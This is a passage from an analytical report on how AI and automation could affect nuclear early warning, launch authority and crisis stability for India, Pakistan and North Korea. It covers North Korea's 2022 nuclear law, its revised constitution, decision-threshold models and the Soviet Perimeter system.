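After the conflict, Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. Akhtar says that this will give Pakistan more ways to respond without nuclear weapons and will separate its conventional forces more clearly from its nuclear ones. The separation would help Indian officers only if they could tell which command had fired a missile during its few minutes of flight, and radar cannot show that. A trained model might help to distinguish the new force's missiles from nuclear ones if the force used only types that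 never carried nuclear warheads and that flew in a recognisable way. India would still have to believe that Pakistan had put no nuclear warheads on those missiles.

### How experts in the region see the danger

Indian and Pakistani experts agree about AI more than their governments' disputes might suggest. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi (2026), a fellow of a New Delhi centre for air power studies, argues that AI is already entering nuclear decisions indirectly. Leaders may make the final choice, but AI can shape the intelligence they receive and how analysts interpret it. She discusses nuclear-armed states in general and names no Indian or Pakistani system, so her paper argues that there is a risk but does not show that either country has adopted AI.

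Sethi fears that AI could make nuclear forces easier to find, weaken confidence in communications, speed up decisions and lead a government to believe that its rival can win. She still thinks deterrence is partly protected from these effects, because an attacker can never be certain of destroying every weapon and a single surviving one could do terrible damage.

The argument is stronger for the attacker than for the defender. Indian leaders may hold back because they cannot be sure of finding all of Pakistan's weapons, but the same uncertainty means Pakistani leaders cannot be sure that enough of those weapons would survive. Sethi acknowledges this when she warns that merely perceiving a rival's advance can push a state towards pre-emption.

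Akhtar describes Pakistan's modernisation as an effort to keep its forces able to survive and retaliate despite Indian missile defences, precision weapons and AI-enabled surveillance. She also worries that misread signals or false positives could cause early escalation. She attributes most of the pressure to India and says outsiders criticise Pakistan's response without looking at its cause.

Mirza and Mujahid go further and say that India is forcing Pakistan to follow it into an AI arms race, and that India's new drone swarms can attack nuclear delivery vehicles. The drone claim is true in a narrow sense, because a drone that can hit a truck can hit a missile launcher, but finding the launcher is harder. The claim is better evidence of what Pakistani analysts fear than of what India can do.

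Khan sees the danger mainly in conventional forces. AI "is not yet running nuclear launch systems" in South Asia, she writes, but it is speeding up the air defences, drones and surveillance that would be in use long before anyone considered a nuclear strike. A radar program might misclassify an object, or an enemy might feed it a false signal. If a commander then retaliated without fully checking the warning, the other side would respond to a real attack, and events could move too fast for political leaders to intervene.

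Khan's commentary gives no evidence for the claim about launch systems, but other evidence fits it. Both countries reserve the decision for senior political leaders, and Sial also thinks Pakistan is unlikely to let AI decide on a launch. Khan's argument doesn't depend on the claim being true, since a government can keep every computer out of its nuclear command and still receive false information from its army.

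Sethi and Khan differ mainly on what needs fixing. Sethi wants firm human control over anything involved in nuclear decisions. If Khan is right, that control would not cover the air defence software most likely to cause problems.

### China's effect on Indian choices

Pakistan plans its nuclear forces around India, but India also has to consider China. Over the past decade, India has put more resources into longer-range weapons that appear to be meant for China, according to Kristensen and Korda, although its rivalry with Pakistan still strongly influences its planning. Stimson Center's *Rajesh Kumar* (2026), an interview with a former head of India's Strategic Forces Command, covers how India can deter both countries at once.

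In 2018 India's army chief said that the country had to keep up with Chinese spending on AI. Boulanin and colleagues saw India's military AI ambitions as partly a reaction to China and other major powers.

Pakistan and China pose different early warning problems for India. A missile from Pakistan could arrive within five to eight minutes, while one from 2,000 km away in China would take about 13 minutes on an ordinary path. The longer flight leaves more time for checking, but a radar that faces west will not cover the northern approach, so India would need more sensors. If it used machine learning, it would also need recordings of both Chinese and Pakistani missiles, because a model trained on short flights from Punjab might do badly with long ones over Tibet.

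Indian planners may see a longer-range radar or a better interceptor as a modest response to China, a much larger neighbour, but it could also help to stop Pakistani missiles. Pakistan has been developing the Ababeel, a missile meant to carry several warheads, partly to prevent Indian defences from neutralising its retaliation. The Ababeel has had few successful tests and was probably not in service in January 2026. If Pakistan deploys it, one launch could send several warheads towards different targets, and India's warning system would have to track them all in the same few minutes.

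## What is known about the Korean peninsula?

North Korea is the most secretive of the three states, but it has publicised its rules for using nuclear weapons in some detail. It has good reason to do so, because a threat to retaliate for an attack on the leadership deters only enemies who know about it. The rules are therefore better evidence of what Kim Jong Un wants his enemies to believe than of what his officers would do.

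### Kim's authority and the law of 2022

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear policy that replaced one from 2013. The official summary, KCNA's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022), presents the weapons as defensive, but the law also sets conditions for using them. As quoted in *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, a commentary from the Stimson Center's 38 North, the law places the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of Kim Jong Un, who has "all decisive powers" over them. A command organisation, whose members he appoints, helps him make decisions about nuclear weapons and carry them out. The law also allows a pre-emptive strike if an attack on important strategic targets seems imminent.

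The best-known clause provides that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

As quoted, the clause doesn't require the attack to be nuclear. When India struck the Nur Khan air base, the worry was that Pakistan might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. North Korean officers could correctly identify a conventional missile and still have a legal reason to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the missile endangered their command system.

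The clause addresses a problem with one-man rule. If only Kim can order a strike, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing him. 38 North describes five ways he could deal with this.

| Model | How retaliation could outlast Kim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Commanders carry out an order that he prepared in advance | The plan cannot adapt, and the order has to get through |
| Devolution | A successor takes over | The successor could become a rival, or might choose not to retaliate |
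| Delegation | Kim decides to strike and leaves the details to commanders | He might decide too late or too early |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders may fire if they lose contact with him | Officers with a poor view of events might fire by mistake |
| Hybrid | Only selected units, such as those with short-range weapons, get advance authority | Those units carry the risks of pre-delegation |

They judged that the 2022 law came closest to the automatic model. They found nothing in it about passing authority to a successor, and they thought pre-delegation would go against Kim's habits. He has replaced his senior commanders much more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests he doesn't trust them much. Their inference is sensible, but it is based on politics and the wording of a law, and none of them had seen the orders that North Korean units hold.

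### What changed in the constitution

In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea's constitution now required a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy killed Kim. *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) attributes the claim to The Telegraph, a British newspaper. The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* attributes it to a briefing by South Korea's intelligence service. *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* (Aris, 2026) quotes a summary according to which automatic retaliation "is now law".

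The supposedly new clause had already been law for more than three years. The version quoted in IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* matches the 2022 law almost word for word, and the Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reported the same rule when that law passed.

The automatic-strike clause also appears to belong to the nuclear policy law rather than the constitution. The News places it in Article 3 of that law. It cannot be in Article 3 of the constitution, which is about citizenship according to Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*. The constitution deals with nuclear command in Article 89, which the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) prints in English. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman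 of the State Affairs Commission, Kim, who "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation. It contains no order for an automatic strike. Some reports, such as Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, confused the law with the constitution.

The English version of Article 89 is based on a text that South Korea's unification ministry obtained. In November 2026 North Korea published the constitution on its web portal, where it had been missing since March 2024. Reddy (2026) writes in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that the official text confirms the earlier reports about Kim's greater powers. In *North Korea drops new constitution*, Cole (2026) cites a South Korean newspaper's finding that the official text agrees with the ministry's version.

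Article 89 is the first article of the constitution to state that Kim commands the nuclear forces and to let him delegate their use. Nuclear policy had already entered the constitution in September 2023, as DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023) reported.

Some accounts link the revision to the US-Israeli attacks that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, earlier in 2026. Andrei Lankov, a specialist on North Korea quoted by IBTimes UK, thinks that North Korea's leaders "must now be terrified". They may well be, and fear could explain why they wanted to advertise the delegation of authority, but it cannot explain a clause that they wrote in 2022. The text that Seoul released probably combines amendments made at several sessions since 2021, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), so some of the changes may be older than the war in Iran.

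Analysts disagree about whether the power to delegate is new. The Institute for the Study of War calls Article 89 North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* considers it highly probable that the article only publicises existing plans, and says the 2022 law already allowed delegation. But 38 North's 2022 commentary found no such authority in that law, and the quoted clauses support the commentary. The Institute is therefore probably right that delegation is new to the published rules, though secret plans may have included it all along.

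Article 89 is also narrower than pre-delegation. It allows Kim to pass authority to a central body he appoints, but doesn't mention missile unit commanders or specify when he would delegate. If he waited for a clear warning, he might be dead before he could delegate. If he delegated at the first sign of trouble, he could lose control of a crisis he might have survived.

### What "automatically" could mean

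People could carry out an automatic strike without a machine making the decision to fire. 38 North points out that the same law has a human organisation assisting Kim throughout. It expects something like an order prepared in advance, which officers would carry out without reviewing it, so "automatically" would describe the officers' duty.

In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee Sangkyu, a researcher at a South Korean defence institute, says he thinks it is excessive to infer delegation or pre-delegation from the clause. He compares the arrangement to Russia's Perimeter, which can send launch orders to surviving missiles after an attack on the leadership, and expects North Korea to try to build something similar in the long term if its technology allows. In *Implication of North Korea’s New Constitution*, Cha and Han (2026) connect Article 89 with a "nuclear trigger" system that North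 Korea introduced in 2023, and see both as ways of making retaliation certain.

None of this is evidence that North Korea has automated the decision, though an officer with strict instructions to fire "immediately" could be as hard to stop as a computer. Even a Perimeter-like system would need a person or program to determine that an enemy had endangered the command system. The law is vague about what counts as endangering it. A destroyed bunker clearly would, but a jammed radio link or an incoming missile might too.

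### What North Korea can detect

North Korea has a weak early warning system, according to APLN. Public sources contain little information about its ground radars, but geometry gives a rough idea of what a good one could do. With the beam assumed for the Indian radar at Ambala, a radar near Pyongyang could detect a missile from Seoul once it had climbed to about 13 km. That would probably happen within the first minute of a flight of about 200 seconds. If the radar then took 20 seconds to establish the missile's course, the leaders would have about two minutes before impact. Mountains or an older radar would reduce that time.

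Low-flying cruise missiles are harder to detect. A missile flying at an altitude of 50 m and a typical subsonic speed of 250 m/s would take about 13 minutes to travel from Seoul to Pyongyang, but a radar antenna 20 m above flat ground would detect it only in the last three minutes.

An aircraft carrying a radar could recover most of that time, and North Korea has been building one. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) tracks the work in satellite images. In October 2023 workers moved an Il-76, a Russian-built cargo plane that had flown for the national airline, into a maintenance area at Pyongyang's airport and put up a security fence. By March 2025 the aircraft had a large radar dome. Later that month North Korea showed Kim on board, according to Army Recognition's *North Korea tests first IL-76 early warning aircraft*.

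A radar aircraft flying 10 km above Pyongyang could see down to the ground roughly as far as Daejeon, 140 km beyond Seoul, if mountains were not in the way. According to TWZ's *Our Best Look At North Korea's New Early-Warning Radar Plane*, North Korea's aircraft should be useful against cruise missiles and drones. But the images show only one converted Il-76. A South Korean expert quoted by Euronews (2025) estimated that North Korea would need at least four aircraft to keep watch around the clock. South Korea has four and plans to buy four more. In a war, the single Il-76 would be an obvious early target, and North Korea could interpret its loss as the start of an attack on the leadership.

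The dome has a triangle on top. On some Chinese radar aircraft, a similar triangle marks three fixed radars that together look in all directions. 38 North considers this a possible sign of Chinese help, but not proof. Russia could also have supplied technology in return for weapons for its war in Ukraine, according to TWZ, which says outsiders do not know. It is also unclear how well the radar works, since a satellite image of a dome cannot show what is inside.

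North Korea put its first reconnaissance satellite into orbit in November 2023 after several failures. Lewis and Stein (2023), in *North Korea’s New Satellite*, call it "a little rough around the edges", and Euronews reports that foreign experts doubt its capability. The satellite would add little to missile warning even if it worked well, because a satellite of this type photographs a place for only a few minutes as it passes. It could help North Korea choose targets or notice that ships have left port.

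### How an attack on the leadership would look

Officers in Pyongyang might get two minutes' warning of a ballistic missile and three minutes' warning of a low-flying cruise missile, or none if the radar missed it. They would get no warning of a bomb planted in a building. In many cases, the first evidence of an attack would be explosions or unanswered phone calls.

Losing contact with Kim's bunker would be weak evidence of an attack on it. Suppose, for illustration, that in a month of crisis the link to the bunker fails once for ordinary reasons, and that the chance of an attack on the bunker is 1 in 100. Even if every attack cut the link, about 100 failures would have ordinary causes for each one caused by an attack. Officers could check a second link, but two cables that run through the same exchange may fail together. An explosion reported by an independent unit would be better evidence.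 Once a conventional war had begun, though, explosions and broken links would be common, and officers would struggle to tell an attempt to kill Kim from the general bombing.

A machine learning model would not be much help in telling an attack on the leadership from an ordinary network fault, because it would have plenty of faults to learn from but no real attacks.

Conventional operations could meet the law's condition by accident. Before sending aircraft over North Korea, the allies would want to destroy its radars and jam its communications. The officers who run the nuclear forces may depend on some of the same equipment, and could then mistake an attempt to protect allied pilots for the first step in a decapitation strike.

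### What North Korea has published about AI

The strongest evidence on AI in North Korea comes from the country's own researchers. 38 North's 2024 survey, *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research*, finds work going back to the 1990s. The government set up an AI research institute in 2013, and many universities have started AI programmes since 2018. Companies advertise phones that recognise faces and voices, and security cameras that use neural networks. Much of the research is civilian, for instance on forecasting droughts or arranging the fuel in a nuclear power reactor.

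The clearest military example is a 2022 paper on a war game, apparently a small artillery fight. The two authors used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest score. The score depended on whether the program won the battle, what share of its shells hit the enemy, and how much of the battle it survived. In its survey, 38 North considers it plausible that North Korea wants to use such simulations for military planning, partly because the paper cites work by a Chinese military researcher. Learning where to aim shells in a game is a different task from learning to recognise a missile on radar.

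Official statements are more ambitious and harder to check. In March 2025, on the same visit as his inspection of the radar aircraft, Kim attended tests of attack drones that reportedly carried AI. At the 2026 Workers' Party congress, he told the country to develop AI and space technology for defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In June 2026, the satellite-imagery company SI Analytics found signs of an upcoming demonstration of fighters and drones working together, but it could not tell how closely integrated they would be (*DPRK Air Force Modernization*, 2026).

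| Evidence | Grade | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on a war game, 2022 | Documented | Research on small battles |
| Phones and cameras with neural networks | Officially asserted | Civilian products, in company advertisements |
| Attack drones with AI, 2025 | Officially asserted | Interest in AI weapons; performance unknown |
| Party congress instructions, 2026 | Officially asserted | An intention |
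| Fighters and drones operating together, 2026 | Inferred | Preparations for a demonstration |
| AI in missile warning | Feared | Nothing specific |
| A machine that could order a nuclear strike | Feared | One reading of "automatically" |

Sanctions make it harder for North Korea to buy the chips used to train large models. According to the survey, its researchers could get around this by renting computing power through foreign cloud services, or by obtaining a trained model as an electronic file. Outsiders don't have a reliable count of the chips North Korea owns or can rent. Its chronic electricity shortages would make a large data centre difficult to run, though the government could give one military site priority.

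Neither limit would stop North Korea from using a small detector. An ordinary computer could run one as small as the wildfire models described earlier. Data is the harder problem, because North Korea probably has few recordings of South Korean and American missiles. A researcher with the same name as one of the war-game authors published a paper in 2023 on transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to a new task with a smaller set of new examples. This technique might let North Korea start from a foreign model that recognises aircraft, but it would still need some examples of those missiles.

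### South Korean and American plans

South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on American ones to deter a nuclear attack. It also has three conventional plans. Kill Chain is a plan for pre-emptive strikes on North Korean missiles and launchers. Korea Air and Missile Defence would try to shoot down any missiles the North still managed to launch. Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, or KMPR, is a decapitation plan that would hit the North's leadership and main military sites. South Korea nevertheless presents both Kill Chain and KMPR as ways to deter a North Korean attack.

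Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that North Korea had roughly 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026, with enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. North Korea has rehearsed nuclear strikes on South Korean air bases, ports and command posts. Seoul is so close to North Korea that if the South Korean government waited for a launch, it could do little except try to intercept the missile.

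However, pre-emption would have to destroy nearly every weapon. If Kill Chain destroyed 90% of the weapons in Han's estimate, between six and ten would remain. Pre-emption would also have to begin on ambiguous evidence. A launcher leaving its shelter may be heading to an exercise, and a solid-fuel missile doesn't need fueling before launch, which removes one of the clearer signs that a launch is coming.

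The allies have far better sensors than the North, including the American infrared satellites. South Korea has bought Green Pine radars from Israel, as India did. It launched its first military reconnaissance satellite in December 2023, less than two weeks after the North's, and has since added radar satellites. But the allies still have blind spots. According to the Lowy Institute's *Pyongyang’s nuclear bomber bluff*, North Korea is expected to use its An-2s, which are old, slow transport planes, to fly commandos behind South Korean lines below radar coverage.

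They also have better data for machine learning. North Korea has launched well over 100 ballistic missiles under Kim Jong Un, and allied sensors have presumably recorded most of them, giving an unusually good record of an opponent's missiles. But the launches involved many types of missile, so there may still be too few of any one type to test a model thoroughly.

The allies keep most of their uses of this data secret. Like the Pentagon, South Korea's defence ministry has announced ambitions for AI, which it made central to its modernisation plan in 2023. The allies probably use learned models to sort satellite images of North Korean bases, since such software is common and analysts have more images than they can study. It is not known whether a model helps to choose Kill Chain targets. Mistakes would matter more there than in missile defence, because a mistaken pre-emptive strike would probably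 start a war, whereas an interceptor fired by mistake may fall into the sea.

### How each side's preparations look to the other

North Korea passed its nuclear law in September 2022. Later that month an American aircraft carrier arrived in South Korea for joint drills, and days later North Korea fired a ballistic missile (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). Each side could describe its action as a response to the other's. The law was partly a response to Kill Chain, which South Korea had developed in response to the North's missiles and which the new government in Seoul had been emphasising.

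The same thing could happen within hours in a crisis. If North Korea stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as analysts writing for 38 North think the automatic model would require, Kim would have to order crews to mount the warheads and drive the launchers out of their shelters. He might do this only to help the weapons survive an attack, but South Korean analysts would see exactly the activity that Kill Chain is supposed to stop. If South Korea then put its strike aircraft on alert and moved its leaders to bunkers, the North's radar aircraft could report many jets in the air, and Kim might conclude that the attack he feared had begun.

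A simple model shows why fear alone can be enough. Let *A* be the harm that a leader expects from a war in which he strikes first, and *B* the greater harm if the enemy does. If he thinks there is a probability *q* that the enemy is about to attack, waiting has an expected harm of *qB*. Striking first looks better when

*q* > *A*/*B*

With invented values of 60 for *A* and 100 for *B*, he would strike if he thought an attack more than 60% likely. If the enemy became better at killing leaders and destroying launchers, *B* might rise to 150, and the threshold would fall to 40%. No leader can measure these quantities, and the model leaves out the chance that talks succeed. But the model shows how a plan meant to deter an opponent can make him quicker to fire, even if nobody intends to carry the plan out.

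Delegation, by contrast, raises the threshold. If Kim believes that his forces would retaliate without him, he has less reason to fire early, and his enemies have less to gain by killing him. But delegation also means that more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. The Institute for the Study of War notes that missile units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with headquarters, so a legal power to delegate doesn't ensure that orders reach them. It also worries that a more robust command could embolden North Korea to provoke the South.

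South Koreans disagree about the North's intentions. An observer quoted by The Korea Times (2026) welcomed the lack of hostile language about Seoul in the new constitution and thought it laid the groundwork for peaceful coexistence. Cha and Han expect the North to use its vague new clause on territory to justify border disputes. The party congress report gives their view some support, as it described South Korea as a "very hostile state and eternal enemy", according to 38 North's *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (2026).

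Their proposed remedies would probably look threatening to North Korea. Han wants South Korea and the United States to share nuclear responsibilities, and Cha and Han want them to discuss bringing American tactical nuclear weapons back to the peninsula. Such weapons might strengthen deterrence, but if they were within range of Kim's headquarters, they would give his officers another reason to fear that any missile from the south was the start of a nuclear attack.

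However, the two sides are not equally exposed to a false alarm. The United States could retaliate from submarines and from its own territory even after losing every base in Korea, so the allies do not need to fire early to preserve their deterrent. Kim has no comparable assurance that he could retaliate after an attack. South Korea is tempted to strike first because it hopes to save Seoul, but a doubtful satellite image is weak grounds for a strike when six surviving North Korean weapons could destroy much of the city.

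## Which states are most tempted to automate a nuclear response?

Two governments that would both prefer peace can still frighten each other into war. If one fears an attack and readies its missiles, the other has more reason to fear one and readies its own, which makes the first government's fear more justified. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the American think tank RAND, the economist Schelling (1958) called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could trap two rational players who both understood their predicament.

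A simplified example with invented numbers shows how each side's fear can increase the other's. Suppose each government sees a 5% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of fear adds 0.8 points to the chance that the fearful side strikes first. The original 5 points then add 4 on the other side, those 4 add 3.2 in return, and so on, until each government sees a 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25% chance of attack, five times the original figure. If each point of fear added only half a point, the total would be 10%.

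Automation could either increase or reduce the extent to which each side's fear feeds the other's. Software that launches weapons on signs of an attack makes a government's fear more dangerous to its opponent, which then has more to fear too. Software that guarantees retaliation after an attack could have the opposite effect, because a government that is sure it can retaliate is under less pressure to act early.

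### When firing looks better than waiting

Suppose that an alarm has reached a leader, who must fire or wait. Let *W* be the loss from firing on a false alarm, and *D* the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. If the attack is real with probability *p*, firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W* and waiting has one of *pD*. Firing therefore looks better when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

Ellsberg (1960) derived the same threshold for American and Soviet leaders in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, another RAND paper, and called it the "critical risk". It is the same as the Korean threshold *A*/*B*, with *A* = *W* and *B* = *W* + *D*. The values below are illustrative, since nobody can measure these losses.

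| *D*, if *W* = 100 | Probability of attack above which firing looks better |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 25% |

*D* depends largely on what would survive an attack. A state that would still have 30 of its 40 missiles loses little by waiting, while one that would have only four left may feel it has to use the others at once. If *D* were zero, a leader would have no reason to fire even when certain that an attack was coming. Ellsberg warned that when the threshold is low, a strike could look rational on the kind of ambiguous evidence that any warning system occasionally produces.

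His remedy was to replace vulnerable weapons with submarines and with hardened or mobile missiles. He thought some new weapons would make matters worse, such as unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy these missiles first, so they would hardly reduce the damage from a well-planned Soviet attack. But they would be useful in an American first strike, so Soviet leaders would have more to lose by waiting. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, also recommended survivable forces as protection against an enemy who attacks because of a false alarm.

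A larger arsenal also reduces the temptation to automate, which is awkward for arms control. Schelling noted in *The strategy of conflict* that worrying about surprise attack can reverse the usual answers about disarmament. Suppose that a state needs ten missiles to survive and that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. To reduce 20 missiles to ten on average, an attacker would have to fire 20 of its own, one at each. To reduce 40 to ten, it would have to fire 80, two at each. By this logic, North Korea's growing arsenal may make Kim Jong Un less likely to fire on a doubtful alarm, although it would make any war much worse.

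### Why a small state might still wait

For a weak state facing a much stronger one, *W* is also very large. If North Korea fired at the United States on a false alarm, the American response would probably end the regime. Firing also could not stop missiles already in the air. If Kim waited through a real attack, he would mainly lose his chance to retaliate and any chance to damage the bases that might launch a second wave. That loss is unlikely to be much worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake, so on a cold calculation he should probably wait unless an attack is more likely than not. A leader with the 25% threshold in the table would have to value revenge enormously.

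But *W* can shrink during a crisis. Suppose a leader thinks nuclear war has a 60% chance of starting within days whatever he does. In six cases out of ten, a mistaken launch would only start that war sooner, so *W* falls from 100 to about 40. With *D* at 100, his threshold drops from 50% to 29%. Mutual fear therefore makes him more inclined to believe an alarm and also lowers the probability at which he would act on it.

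A more accurate warning system can make such a leader more dangerous unless something also reduces *D* or gives him another way to check alarms. In the imaginary warning system, alarms had a 9% chance of being real until machine learning cut false alarms tenfold and raised the chance to about 50%. A leader with a threshold of 40% would have ignored every alarm from the old system but would fire on every alarm from the new one, and about half of his launches would be mistakes.

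Leaders will not make this calculation in a crisis, and their sense of the odds may have little to do with the evidence. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could amplify human blind spots and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

### Do states with secure forces hold back?

Horowitz also argues that states that doubt their second-strike capability have more to gain from taking risks with AI. He assumes that some kinds of automation would make nuclear forces faster or let them stay in the air or at sea for longer, but would also make them less reliable. A state that is confident in its second-strike capability has little need for the extra speed and endurance, so it has little reason to accept lower reliability. North Korea "or even Pakistan", he writes, may see itself as highly vulnerable, and might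 therefore be relatively more tempted. He adds that this holds only if all else is equal and that it remains an empirical question.

The United States fits the claim that secure states are less tempted to automate. Horowitz reports that its senior officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles said he wanted people on board the new B-21 bomber because he liked "the man in the loop". Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. However, confidence in its ability to retaliate may not be the reason. The American military has trouble validating AI for any critical system, and it would have the same trouble if it had fewer submarines and were less sure it could retaliate.

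Russia fits less well. It has a large nuclear force that includes submarines, but Vladimir Putin has described an underwater drone, Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon and could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional weakness relative to the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but fear of losing a conventional war is a different motive from fear of being unable to retaliate. North Korea and Pakistan have reason for both fears, so if either automated its nuclear response, it would be hard to tell which fear was responsible.

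Fear of conventional defeat may be the more important motive for Pakistan. Horowitz suggests that AI could speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing before they can make a reasoned nuclear decision, which could push them towards launch on warning or pre-delegation. Pakistan already plans for an Indian invasion within days. But as Horowitz also points out, nuclear war plans have always had to allow for battlefield setbacks, so a faster defeat need not undermine deterrence. The danger is greater if conventional and nuclear forces share communications, because an attack on one may then disable the other.

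### Would automation reassure a weak state?

Horowitz's argument also requires a vulnerable state to believe that automation would make it safer, which is doubtful if the system is unreliable. Suppose an automatic system has a 1% chance each year of launching by mistake, which adds up to about an 18% chance of at least one mistaken launch over 20 years. If a nuclear war started by mistake is as bad as one started by an enemy attack, the system is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. A state that thought its yearly risk of attack was 1% would gain nothing even if the system deterred every attack.

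A frightened leader may think the risk of attack is much higher than that, and may also underestimate the risk of a mistake. In a 2026 interview in Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz said he could easily imagine AI in nuclear command being destabilising early on, before people understood how to use it. The most vulnerable states have the strongest motive to adopt it that early.

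Leaders also want to control whether a conflict escalates, and a machine that launches by itself takes that choice away. Horowitz counts this among the reasons to think that the danger is exaggerated. The objection is strong against a system that runs all the time. It is weaker against one that a leader switches on only when he thinks he is about to die or lose contact with his forces, because he would then be giving up control that he expected to lose anyway. But explosions and broken communications would make a mistaken launch most likely at that moment.

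A state can also make retaliation more certain in simpler ways, such as building more mobile launchers, putting missiles on submarines, or giving trusted officers sealed orders. Pakistan already has mobile launchers and is developing a cruise missile for submarines. Its military helps to run the nuclear command, so giving officers the authority to launch in advance would be a smaller political step there than in North Korea. As long as Pakistan stores its warheads in parts, a computer would have no assembled weapon to launch. Pakistan may be more tempted by automation than India, whose submarines and larger territory give it a better chance of retaliating, but Pakistan has good alternatives.

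Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI combined with drones, phone hacking and sensors in space can now track mobile targets that until recently nobody could track reliably. If leaders believe this, they could feel less reassured by hiding their weapons, and automated retaliation will look better by comparison, whether or not the tracking works.

### Leaders who distrust their officers

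The strongest reason to expect North Korea to automate may be political. Horowitz argues that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and may fear that an officer would refuse an order to use nuclear weapons. An algorithm would leave fewer people between the leader and the launch, and loyalists at one central post could run it. He acknowledges that autocrats also like to centralise force, so they may at first not want to hand any of it to machines. All else being equal, he expects their distrust of people to outweigh that reluctance.

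This distrust also weakens the case for pre-delegation as a cheaper substitute for automation, because an officer, unlike a machine, could plot against Kim. An officer authorised to fire after Kim's death would hold that power while Kim was alive, and could use it to threaten him or start a war without him.

But a dictator who replaces officers with software has to trust the people who write and repair it. A disloyal programmer could sabotage the system without anyone noticing until it was needed, and wouldn't have to persuade others to follow him, as a disloyal general would. Horowitz notes that some autocrats protect themselves by setting up several armed organisations to watch each other, and a single central system would undo that protection. He thinks Leninist regimes such as China are less likely to divide their forces this way and so might be more open to centralising.

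The officers an autocrat distrusts are also his last check on a false alarm. A leader worried about disobedience may see little difference between an officer who doubts a computer's warning, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, and one who would refuse to fire.

### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which many accounts call Dead Hand, because it worried that an American attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system worked. After someone activated it, a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, Perimeter checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in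 a protected bunker.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' account, *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers in the bunker would then launch small command rockets that would fly across the country and launch all the remaining Soviet missiles.

Accounts differ on which steps the system carried out and which it left to people. Horowitz writes that by most accounts the system would notify the General Staff of an attack and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer authority to local commanders and fire the communication rockets itself. In that version, people still launch the nuclear missiles, but nobody has to decide to send the order. It also matters whether the generals' silence was enough to trigger the transfer or the communication link had to be broken, because living generals may stay silent while they argue about what to do.

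Experts also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter, and some reports suggest that Russia still has it in some form. Horowitz's account draws partly on interviews that two Soviet insiders gave in the early 1990s. It is perhaps safest to conclude that the Soviet Union built at least part of a system that automated the transfer of launch authority but kept a person in the process before launch. Perimeter used fixed rules and no machine learning.

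A system like this lowers *D* in the threshold. Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm, because the missiles would still launch if the attack was real and killed them. The system also required a nuclear explosion, so it could not be triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds, which caused the false alarm Petrov faced. This is the best case for automating retaliation, and it holds even if the enemy doesn't know about the system. But the system can deter only an enemy who knows about it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recalls that the title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove* makes this point when he complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret.

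A North Korean copy of the system would be much more dangerous, because Kim also has to fear conventional weapons. A conventional bomb that killed him in his bunker would produce no radiation, and in a war its shock would be one of many. A system that responded only to nuclear explosions would miss the attack he may fear most, while one that responded to losing contact with him could be triggered by an ordinary cable fault. The condition in North Korea's law is that an attack has endangered the command system, and no sensor measures that directly.

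Governments have no agreed definition of a "human in the loop", according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Three officers in a bunker would probably count, even though they might know only that the ground had shaken and Moscow was not answering.

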